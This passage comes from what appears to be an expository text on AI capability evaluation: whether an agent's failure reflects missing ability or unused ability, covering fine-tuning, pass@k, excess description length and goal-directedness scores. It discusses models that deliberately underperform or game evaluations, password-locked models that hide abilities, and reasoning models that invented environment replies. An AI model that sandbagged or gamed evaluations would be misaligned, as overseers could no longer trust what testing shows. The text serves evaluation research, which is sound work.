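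The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes four kinds of evaluation in his essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), which Redwood Research discusses, and asks what an evaluator must assume to trust each one. The last column of the table states each assumption in terms that also apply to an agent with no motive to mislead.

| Kind of evaluation | Hubinger's assumption | Ordinary counterpart |
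|---|---|---|
| Testing without training | No evaluation gaming | The prompt produces a real attempt |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | No exploration hacking | Some attempts succeed |
| Supervised fine-tuning on examples like those in the test | No gradient hacking | Training is able to change the behaviour |
| Examining how the model works inside | He leaves this open | None |

Hubinger worries that a model might deliberately underperform, which would break the first three assumptions. He considers supervised fine-tuning the most reliable of the three, probably until models are well beyond human ability, and recommends reinforcement learning for tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate. He restricts both kinds of training to questions of capability, since they show what a model can do after training, not what it would do by default. An evaluator who trains the coding agent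 until it runs tests unasked therefore learns nothing about how inclined it was to run them before.

Redwood Research worries about more ordinary failures. One is that evaluators may have too few examples. If they have ten tasks and use five for training and five for testing, the agent's weakness may lie in a single task that they put in the test set. A rare failure also adds very little to the training loss, so training may not remove it.

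People may also be unable to provide a good enough training signal. Demonstrators can't show a performance better than their own, and graders can't reward an improvement they don't recognise. The best method for an agent may also differ from the best method for a person. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent that learns to work at a person's slower, more deliberate pace may do worse than it would with its own methods. For example, a programmer who demonstrates one careful test run at the end of a session may teach a coding agent a routine that suits it badly.

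Further training may even be unable to bring out some abilities. The essay describes a hypothetical model that learns during use by updating an internal memory. It was originally trained to learn over days, and that skill happened to extend to months. If developers can't train the model directly over months, they can't fine-tune it for the longer-term skill either. This example is speculative, but it shows a limit of every test with a planted restriction, because researchers can only hide an ability that they already know how to bring out.

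### How much success and failure prove

Success under elicitation is much stronger evidence that an agent had an ability than failure is that it lacked one. An agent that lacked the ability beforehand could succeed only through luck, a faulty score, or training that taught the ability, and repeated runs and careful reading can rule out the first two. A failure could come from bad demonstrations, too few demonstrations, a score that never rewarded anything, an unlucky training run, an unsuitable method, or a real lack of ability.

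A small calculation shows the difference. Before the test, the evaluator gives some odds that the agent has the ability. The result changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(result | ability) / P(result | no ability)

Suppose a method brings out an ability in 70 per cent of cases where the agent has it, and produces a misleading success in 2 per cent of cases where it doesn't. If the odds that the agent has the ability start out even, a success raises them to 35 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent. A failure lowers them to 0.30/0.98, a probability of about 23 per cent. If the method brings out the ability in only half of the cases where the agent has it, the probability after a failure is about 34 per cent.

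The 2 per cent figure is optimistic for fine-tuning. If the training can teach the ability to 40 per cent of agents that lack it, a success multiplies the odds that the agent already had the ability by only 1.75. Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure only if the training is kept small enough not to teach the task.

Repeated failures to find an ability strengthen the evidence that the agent lacks it only if they have different causes. If each of three methods finds half of the abilities that are there, and they fail independently, the chance of missing an ability falls from 50 per cent with one method to about 12 per cent with all three. Three training runs on the same poor demonstrations don't reduce the chance this much, because whatever made the first run fail will probably make the others fail too.

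The evaluator can estimate how often her method works by trying it on an ability she has hidden herself. METR suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model. For agent B, she could take a similar agent that does run test suites, lock that ability, and see whether her demonstrations restore it. If they don't, B's failure is almost no evidence that it lacks the ability. If they restore it in 18 of 20 attempts, B's failure is stronger evidence, though weaker than that success rate implies, because planted restrictions are probably easier to remove than natural ones.

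She should then report what she tried, for instance that B ran the tests in 14 of 200 runs after five training runs on 300 demonstrations by experienced programmers, all from projects with the same test program. That gives a reader more to judge by than saying that B can't run tests, and it shows what somebody else might try next.

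## Telling an ability brought out from one newly taught

Suppose the evaluator fine-tunes agent B on 300 demonstrations, and B then runs the tests successfully in 150 of 200 runs, up from 10. The agent that succeeds has different weights from the one that left the tests undone. Training may only have got B to use a test program it could already operate. Or B may have learned to operate the program from the demonstrations, in which case its success is no evidence that it could have run the tests before.

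Scores before and after training can't show whether the training brought out an ability or taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same starting score, and that both can improve with more data. The final score doesn't help much either. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) cites a finding from image recognition that, with longer training, networks starting from random weights could close much or all of their gap to pretrained ones. The evaluator therefore has to look at how fast B learned, what the demonstrations contained, and how much the training changed B.

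### Learning speed

Shah and colleagues define capability by how much faster it is to tune a model than to train one from scratch, which suggests comparing two learning curves. The evaluator trains B and a control model on the same demonstrations, and tests both on new projects after 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 demonstrations. If B succeeds in 60 per cent of runs after 10 demonstrations and the control needs 300 to do as well, B had a large head start.

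A weaker agent that can fix bugs but has never operated a test program is a better control than a network with random weights. So is an early version of B, if the developer kept one. A network with random weights fits the literal meaning of "from scratch", but it can't read a bug report, and almost any pretrained model would learn faster.

Existing abilities seem to make training easier. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) compared pretrained models that had strongly relevant abilities with ones that had weakly relevant abilities. On a counting task, models with a strongly relevant ability did well after fine-tuning even at a small learning rate, where each training step changes the weights only slightly. The evaluator has to infer in the other direction, from easy training to an existing ability. That inference is weaker, because B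 may learn everything faster than the control does. To allow for this, she can keep the model the same and change the task.

### Control tasks

This idea comes from research on *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activations. If a probe predicts parts of speech well, the activations may encode them, or the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these explanations by giving each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45, and keeping that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They then computed

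selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with one hidden layer of neurons scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech, but also 92.8 per cent on the random tags, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent, a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe did almost equally well on the real task, but its success is much better evidence about the activations. Training part-of-speech probes on fewer examples also made them more selective, presumably because a real regularity takes fewer examples to learn than arbitrary tags do.

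For B, the evaluator can invent a test program with made-up commands and write demonstrations of it that are as long and varied as those for the real program. She then trains one copy of B on each set. If B masters the real program after 10 demonstrations and the invented one only after 200, it probably already had some ability with the real one before training. If it masters both after 10, B can learn a new program from that few demonstrations, so its success after training is weak evidence about what it could do before.

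*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because their tags are random. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests had suggested that this probe was the most selective. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The same doubt applies to B, because its general knowledge of command lines may help it learn an invented program. The invented program should therefore differ from the real one only in the details that B may already have known.

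A control can also test one specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states along a chain of reasoning would lead to success. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising a state's position. To check this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main comparison beat their controls, so they had learned more than position.

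In B's case, the demonstrations may have taught only the habit of running some program before submitting. The evaluator can train another copy on sessions that end with running a code formatter. If that copy also starts to run the test suite, it can't have learned how from the demonstrations, because they never show a test program.

### Content that the demonstrations lack

She can apply the same reasoning to the test items. Suppose all 300 demonstrations use one test program, and she then gives B projects that use another, whose commands appear in neither the demonstrations nor the project's files. If B issues the right command on its first attempt across many projects, it must have known the command before training.

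But B may have known the command without being able to use it at the right moment. Training may also have taught B a method that works beyond the examples, as a child who learns long division on some numbers can then divide others. If B finds the second program's command by reading its help text, it may have learned to check help text from the demonstrations. The evaluator has to read the transcripts to see whether B recalled the command or searched for it.

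Similarly, if training on a narrow set of cases improves performance on a wide range of others, that suggests the ability was already there. After training B on bug repairs, she can check whether it runs tests when it writes new features, or whether it can name the right command when asked in writing. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this kind of transfer in their password-locked models, where demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. A lack of transfer is weaker evidence that the ability is new, because one of the models that Taylor and colleagues restricted had its abilities all along and still gained very little from demonstrations of other tasks.

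### Counting parameters and bits

Another approach is to limit how much training can change. Donoway and colleagues tried this in an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's weights, and measured how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning this recovered:

share recovered = (score with few weights trained − score before training) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before training)

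Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. Across several model families and sizes, the share recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained weights increased.

At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text. That is too little for a test program's manual, so if B learns to run tests under such a limit, most of what it needs must already have been in its other weights. The limit keeps training from teaching a long method, but it leaves room for a cue to start, since "Run the test suite before you finish" is only 36 characters long.

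The number of weights trained isn't a pure measure of what was missing, either. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), which also trained random subsets of weights, notes that larger datasets need more of them. The share recovered also depends on what full fine-tuning achieves. If full fine-tuning raises B's success rate from 5 to 9 per cent, recovering 95 per cent of that gap means little, because B still succeeds less than 9 per cent of the time.

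In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway and colleagues measure learning in bits instead. If a model gives the correct answer a probability P, its loss on that answer is −log₂ P, which is also the number of bits it takes to encode the answer using the model's predictions. An answer with a probability of 1/16 costs 4 bits. For n training examples, the *excess description length* is

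EDL = (sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it) − n × (average loss of the final model on new examples)

They explain EDL with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with the same model. Alice sends Bob the training answers one at a time, and both update their copies in the same way after each answer, so Bob ends up with Alice's trained model without receiving its weights. EDL is the part of her message that made the model better at new examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a closely related quantity as the area between the learning curve and its final level.

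Two invented agents show how this can distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it. Both start by giving the right test command a probability of 1/16, which is a loss of 4 bits per demonstration, and both end with an average loss of 0.5 bits. Agent C reaches 0.5 bits after one demonstration, while agent D makes no progress until it has trained on 60.

| Demonstrations | C: EDL in bits | C: per demonstration | D: EDL in bits | D: per demonstration |
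|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 3.5 | 0.06 | 210 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 210 | 2.1 |

After 100 demonstrations, the agents do equally well, but D has absorbed 60 times as much information as C. The amount absorbed per demonstration falls steadily for C but rises for D before it falls. Donoway and colleagues describe the same two patterns and report finding them in arithmetic and reasoning experiments on Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. The best evidence is that when they first taught a model a skill the task required, such as multiplication, the task went from looking taught to looking elicited, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Shuffling the answers at random brought the EDL down to nearly zero, so the measure doesn't count memorising. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports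 that a few bits in a single example can often bring out a large part of a model's best performance if the ability was already there.

The measure depends on the training algorithm and so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. A model may also learn the format of the answers early, which can hide the pattern of the ability itself, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. For B, that would be the test command and its arguments. The result also depends on the mix of test items. If only 1 per cent of the projects use an unusual test program, learning to operate it barely changes the average loss, and the EDL will be small even though the training taught B something new.

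EDL also has a problem in principle, because a small amount of information can make the difference between being unable and being able. In the earlier example of the combination lock, the six-digit combination is about 20 bits, a tiny amount by the standards of fine-tuning, but someone who doesn't know it can't open the lock except by luck or a very long search. Similarly, if B lacks one fact, such as the name of the test command, a single demonstration can supply it, and the EDL will look like that of an ability B already had. A low EDL is therefore good evidence that B already had most of what it needed, but B may still have been unable to run the tests. The evaluator can rule out a missing fact of this kind by testing B on commands that the demonstrations don't contain.

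None of these measures has a natural cut-off between eliciting and teaching. An evaluator can roughly estimate the cut-off for her own method by measuring models whose abilities she knows, including password-locked ones like those Hofstätter and colleagues trained.

### One success in a hundred tries

Repeated sampling avoids the changed-model problem because it leaves the weights alone. The evaluator runs the same agent many times and looks for at least one success. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.02 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. Researchers call the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries its *pass@k*. If p were 0.02 on every task, an agent would have an expected pass@100 of about 87 per cent, even though it would fail about 98 per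 cent of individual runs.

Whether such an agent "could have acted" in the single run where it didn't depends on how often it tries, as with agent B's instructed runs. If it tries in every run and fails in 98 per cent of them, we'd expect a single run to fail however much the agent wanted to test. If it tries in only 2 per cent of runs and always succeeds when it does, its pass@100 is the same, but it could have acted and didn't because it seldom tries.

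The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of success. If an agent always succeeds on 2 projects in 100 and never on the rest, its average success rate is again 2 per cent, but a hundred tries at each project will solve only those 2. She should therefore apply the formula to each project's own success rate and average the results.

With many tries, an agent can also succeed by guessing. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 99 per cent chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. This matters less for B than for many benchmarks, because it is hard to run a test suite by accident.

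### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Pass@k is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning that rewards automatically checkable results, such as a correct mathematical answer or a program that passes its tests. If this training only makes existing abilities more reliable, an agent's success afterwards is good evidence that it had the ability before training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning brings out reasoning abilities a model already has rather than teaching it new ones. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, an original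 model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one try from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share solved within 256 tries.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the original models were guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved from a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25. On two competition problems, they measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that these resembled answers it was already likely to give. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the original models and didn't go beyond what those models could already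 do.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* why training may make a model worse at hard problems. If the model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time, 98 per cent of groups of eight attempts include at least one success, but if it solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, only 8 per cent do. The easier problems therefore determine most of the changes to the weights.

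They nevertheless found signs that training had added something new. When they fine-tuned the original model on its own correct answers, its score on test problems barely rose, from 62.6 to 63.4 per cent. When they fine-tuned it on answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning, the score rose to 74.2 per cent. They take this to mean that reinforcement learning led to answers of a quality that the original model did not produce. That seems a little too strong, since the original model could have been capable of such answers but produced them only rarely. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

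*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replies to Yue and colleagues by arguing the opposite. It considers problems that need several steps in a row. A model that gets each of five steps right 30 per cent of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3^5). If it gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, it solves the problem about 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5). The paper counts a model as incapable of a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3 per cent, and capable if the rate is at least 12.5 per cent, so by its standard the improvement creates a new ability.

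To test the idea, they invented four systems of algebra that couldn't have appeared in the models' earlier training, and trained the models only on problems with a single operation. They then tested the models on 800 problems with two to five operations. Training moved some of these problems from the incapable range to the capable one. The product of the success rates on single steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

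The disagreement is partly about how often a model must succeed before a problem counts as within its reach. With a success rate of 0.24 per cent, a model has about a 27 per cent chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 tries, and about a 92 per cent chance in 1,024, the highest number that Yue and colleagues mention as realistic. They would probably count the problem as within the model's reach, while Wang and colleagues count it as out of reach. Both sides can therefore accept that training raised the rate from 0.24 to 17 per cent. The standard of Wang and colleagues is much more relevant to whether an agent with one chance to act could have acted. By that standard, reinforcement learning can give an agent a new ability even if it only improves skills the agent already had.

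Other evidence comes from problems that a model never solves before training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@256 to training for too long, and reports that some problems the original model failed to solve in 256 tries became solvable. With further training, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's. This counts against the claim that training can't go beyond the original model. But a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

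Opinion remains divided. *AGPO* (2026) accepts the view of Yue and colleagues, while *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) considers it unclear how far models can learn completely new skills through reinforcement learning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that training makes a model more consistent on tasks it already manages and may produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond its reach. This seems the most plausible position, and it means the evaluator should measure B's success rate before reinforcement learning, over as many runs as is practical. If B already succeeds in 5 per cent of runs, later success mostly reflects greater reliability. If it has never succeeded in 1,000 runs, she shouldn't assume that training only brought out an existing ability.

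Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on demonstrations, in this case a stronger model's written reasoning, extended the range of problems a model could solve. Kim and colleagues compared a published model, trained on a reported 800,000 answers from a stronger one, with a model of their own, trained only on questions the original model could already answer. Both became more accurate, but only the published model had a meaningfully higher pass@k, which Kim and colleagues attribute to new knowledge in its training data.

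The evaluator could therefore train B only on its own successful runs, which contain nothing from a stronger agent or a human expert. If B then becomes reliable on new projects, it probably already had the parts of the ability. But Kim and colleagues' result suggests that this training may hardly improve B, so the demonstrations least likely to teach B anything new may also be the least effective at bringing out an ability it already has.

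### Examples in the prompt

Solved examples in a prompt don't change the weights, so the agent that succeeds is the same model that didn't act without them. But the examples can still supply something the unprompted session lacked, by revealing the expected format, teaching a method or inducing a habit. The evaluator should treat each of these differently.

Her argument is strongest when an example only reveals the format of the answer. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4" and "a simple addition problem". One solved example is enough to show which kind of answer the user wants, and if the model then answers "4", it would be odd to conclude that it had just learned to add. Yue and colleagues nevertheless left solved examples out of their prompts for the original models, to avoid affecting how these models reasoned. Without examples, the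 models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but with enough tries they solved hard problems in the correct format.

Examples in a prompt can also teach a model something new. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes a comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on knowledge that researchers had kept out of a model's pre-training. With the same data, models that had the new knowledge in the prompt made several kinds of inference from it more flexibly than models that learned it by fine-tuning. The models couldn't have had this knowledge before, so the prompt must have supplied it. If B runs an unfamiliar test program after reading three sessions in which somebody else runs it, the evaluator can't assume that B could have run it without reading them.

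She can investigate this by making the examples wrong in one respect. Suppose each example session runs a test program, but with a command that doesn't suit the project. If B still issues the right command for its own project, the examples can't have supplied it, though they may have given B the idea of testing. If B copies the wrong command, the result is harder to interpret, because a model may follow bad examples despite having the ability, as Codex did with the buggy examples.

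Shah and colleagues give a clear case of an induced habit. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 in a dialogue, asking the user for the value of any unknown letter. The prompt contained ten examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often asked the user a pointless question, "What's 6?", even though the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. After the user replied "6", it gave the right answer, 8.

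Gopher could probably add 6 and 2 without help, since it gave the answer after the user had told it nothing new. An evaluator who saw only its question might have concluded otherwise. Shah and colleagues describe Gopher as pursuing the goal of asking at least one question before it answers, but this may not be a stable preference for asking over answering. Every example in the prompt contained questions, so the habit may exist only in sessions that begin with those examples, whereas a stable preference should show up in other sessions too. An evaluator could test this by replacing some of the ten examples with expressions that have no unknowns and seeing whether the pointless questions stop.

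In the same way, examples can induce a habit of running tests. If every example session in B's prompt ends with a test run, B may try to run tests even in a project that has none. Including a few sessions in which the agent rightly submits without testing would show whether B can tell projects that have tests from those that don't, or is only repeating the pattern.

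## Estimating ability from the parts of a task

Instructions, worked examples and fine-tuning aim to make the agent perform the whole behaviour, and each may supply something that the unprompted session lacked. An evaluator can instead test the parts of the behaviour separately, estimate how well the agent would do if it combined those abilities, and compare that estimate with what it did. This method requires neither changing the weights nor asking for the whole behaviour.

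For the coding agent, one part is recognising that a patch needs testing. An instructed run can't test this ability, but the evaluator can show the agent finished patches in separate sessions and ask what remains to be done. Suppose the agent mentions testing for 90 per cent of the patches that need it, finds the right command in 95 per cent of projects when asked, and gets the suite to finish in 90 per cent of projects when given the command. If these successes are independent and the agent does each part as well in combination as it does alone, it should run the tests in 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 77 per cent, of its ordinary sessions. If it does so in only 4 per cent, weakness in these three abilities explains few of the omissions. However, the question about finished patches prompts the agent to look for something missing, which nothing in an ordinary session does.

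### A score for unused ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of ability − random return)

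The return is the agent's average reward on the task over many runs. An agent that does no better than random choice scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly. A score above 1 means the evaluator underestimated the agent's abilities.

In their simplest task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the agent can find out its height only by measuring. The measurements have noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. In the prompt, the researchers warn the agent about the noise and tell it that it may measure as often as it likes. In a separate task, the agent only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate an agent that uses this ability fully.

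1. Take the true block heights from one of the agent's tower-building runs, along with the height of the tower it built.
2. For each block, draw one of the recorded errors at random and add it to the true height. This gives an estimate as good as the agent's own.
3. Pick the two blocks with the highest estimates and record the true height of the tower they would make.
4. Pick two blocks at random and record the height of that tower too.
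5. Repeat this 10,000 times and average each of the three heights.

Suppose that random towers average 15.0 cm, the agent's own towers average 15.8 cm, and towers that made full use of its measuring ability would average 17.0 cm. Its score is (15.8 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0), or 0.4, so it achieved 40 per cent of the improvement over chance that its measuring ability made possible. With four blocks, perfect knowledge of the heights would also give an average of 17.0 cm, so this agent must measure almost perfectly when measuring is its only task. An agent that measured less accurately, and so could average only 16.0 cm, would score 0.8 for the same towers.

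"Full use" here is relative to the agent's effort in the small task, which may be less than its best. The average of n measurements has a typical error of 10/√n per cent, so 16 measurements reduce it to 2.5 per cent and more would reduce it further. The simulation uses the errors the agent made with however many measurements it chose to take in the small task. The score therefore compares the agent's diligence in the two tasks, and an agent that is equally careless in both can score 1.

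Everitt and colleagues also had the agent divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The parts of this task are thinking of possible arrangements, working out the heights and choosing the best arrangement. In a harder version, the agent also had to build the towers, one in five of its actions went wrong at random, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. A final version added noisy measurements to these difficulties.

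### Fewer measurements in larger tasks

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task 30 times with three blocks, 30 times with four and 30 times with five. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall could have been due to chance.

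Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. One run is unusually informative because Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then went ahead without doing so. Its towers were worse than they could have been.

A long prompt can also degrade a model's performance, which would make the larger task harder without any change in effort. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the measurements one block at a time in a single session, and then asked for the towers. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the work themselves, although they had at least as much text to process. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, and the check didn't include models from the other two companies. The check is also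 evidence that the Gemini models could turn their own estimates into a good tower. But it doesn't show that they could have organised the steps themselves, because the researchers had supplied the order.

When the system prompt told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it built slightly taller towers, but they remained well below the height its measuring ability allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. An evaluator who relied on encouragement alone would have underestimated its ability, so testing the parts of a task can reveal ability that prompting doesn't.

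The models' ranking was much the same across the four tasks, and mostly the same when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests a fairly stable trait, but all of these tasks involve stacking blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. The models are also well out of date, and attempts to include reasoning models failed because these often invented the environment's replies. The later studies below test whether the assumptions behind the score hold for newer models, but they don't compute the score.

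### Do small tasks show an agent's best?

The method assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. Everitt and colleagues think their results vindicate this assumption, because if it were false, the models would have scored 1 or the length of the prompt would have explained the loss. The results show that models do better on the small tasks, but the models may still not be doing their best on them.

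The paper gives a reason to suspect this. It uses the measuring task to estimate ability, but also counts the measurements in that task as an alternative sign of goal-directedness, and finds that the two rankings largely agree. If the less goal-directed models also stop measuring early in the small task, the simulation underestimates their ability and their scores come out too high. The true differences between models would then be larger than reported. For the coding agent, this means a poor result on a part isn't conclusive either, and the evaluator should try as hard to elicit good performance on each part as on the whole task.

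A similar loss appears in much newer models. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts, then put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. With ten difficult science questions in a prompt, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell by about 7 percentage points. The researchers measured its accuracy on single questions in fresh runs, so the loss isn't caused by selecting questions the model had answered correctly by luck.

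In the open models, where they could read the reasoning, each question received less of it as the number of questions k grew:

reasoning per question in the group ≈ k^m × reasoning when alone

The median value of m was −0.54, so a question in a group of ten received about 29 per cent of the reasoning it got alone. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning, and little or not at all on simple factual ones. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so the models hadn't run out of context. Cutting the reasoning short from outside lowered accuracy similarly, which supports the view that the missing reasoning caused the errors.

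The effect on Opus 5 was milder. In groups of six drawn from the full set of science questions, its output per question fell by 18 per cent and its accuracy by 0.9 points, whereas one small open model lost 25.5 points. The effect is likely to matter most for an agent whose larger task contains a step that needs a lot of thought. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tests other surroundings, placing a problem after a long irrelevant text, beside a second problem, or late in a conversation. Li and colleagues report that reasoning becomes shorter there too, and that models check their own work less.

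Li and colleagues describe this as a failure to allocate effort and say that they don't know its cause, so it may not be laziness. If a model can't judge how much reasoning each part of a large task needs, it lacks an ability that no test of a single part measures. Even when the model could have allocated its effort better, low effort might explain its behavior instead of a preference. Researchers could investigate the tower builders by requiring ten measurements of each block in the larger task. If the towers then reached the predicted height, the models could use precise measurements and had just taken too few.

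### Combining the parts

Small weaknesses compound quickly when success rates are multiplied, as three were in the calculation for the coding agent. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) gives an example from long command-line tasks, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed a typical segment 88 per cent of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 74 per cent. Over six segments, these rates fell to 47 and 16 per cent. A modest difference in reliability explains the whole gap, but an evaluator who saw only the final figures might think that the second model had given up.

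Each of those rates is the share of runs that passed a segment of the long task after reaching it, so the rates must multiply to roughly the final result, which isn't true of rates from isolated tests. *LEAD* (2026) calls the difference between success on a composed task and the product of the success rates on its parts the *compositionality gap*, a term from earlier work by Press and colleagues. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents' failures, concludes that competence at the parts does not reliably add up to success on the whole. It suggests that agents are bad at noticing and undoing early mistakes, so long runs fail more often than a constant error rate would predict. A test that ends after one part doesn't measure how well an agent recovers from mistakes in earlier parts.

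Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if the agent doesn't see how the parts fit together, because a lack of planning ability would then look like a lack of goal-directedness. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, such as measuring before stacking. But in three of the four tasks, they had to add a nudge to the prompt before all the models reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best. So the prompt supplied some of the planning, which is acceptable as long as the evaluator claims only what the agent can do with such a prompt.

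Mathematics allows a stricter test because researchers can give the model the intermediate results. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write a list of intermediate goals (milestones) for each of 354 problems. They tested six models on each milestone alone, then on the full problem with no help, with the list, and with the list and the answer to every milestone. The table shows how many problems one 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, and includes results for several controls.

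| Help with the full problem | Problems solved, of 354 |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| A list of milestones from another problem | 78 |
| General advice to break the problem down | 96 |
| The right list | 123 |
| The right list with wrong answers | 119 |
| The right list with the right answers | 140 |

General advice didn't help this model, but knowing the particular steps did. Models solved every milestone by itself but never the full problem, whatever help they got, on 33 to 48 per cent of the problems, depending on the model. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24 to 37 per cent.

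These percentages overstate how often combining is the obstacle. The researchers chose problems that a small model failed as wholes but could solve in parts, so the set is full of such cases by design. The "gap" also includes the final step, which joins the milestones into an answer, because the researchers left it untested to avoid revealing the answer. Some lists left out another necessary step. When the researchers took 18 problems that they had classified as real failures to combine and gave another 8-billion-parameter model the answers to all the milestones, it solved 16 of them at least once. The best evidence that combining can be the obstacle comes from a single problem. That model solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but it failed the whole problem eight times out of eight even when given both answers. A different model solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help.

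Agents do sometimes fail to combine the parts of a task, but it is hard to say how often. The 77 per cent predicted for the coding agent is best treated as an upper estimate. The evaluator should test the same prediction method on a behaviour with similar parts that the agent does perform, such as running a code formatter. If that prediction is roughly accurate, the one for the test suite deserves more trust.

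### Does one task require another?

The Codex researchers' definition of capability also allows an inference in the opposite direction, from a whole task to one of its parts. A model counts as capable of X if it can do some task Y that requires X. But an observer who sees only inputs and outputs can't know that Y requires X. At most, she can know that Y requires something whose result would also determine the answer to X.

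An evaluator who sees the coding agent repair a bug correctly can't be sure that it can diagnose the cause of such bugs. The agent may have remembered the project's published patch without being able to work out the cause from it, even though the patch contains enough information to do so. Even if the agent worked out the patch itself, it might have used a rule that covers the cause along with much else, and be unable to apply the part about the cause separately.

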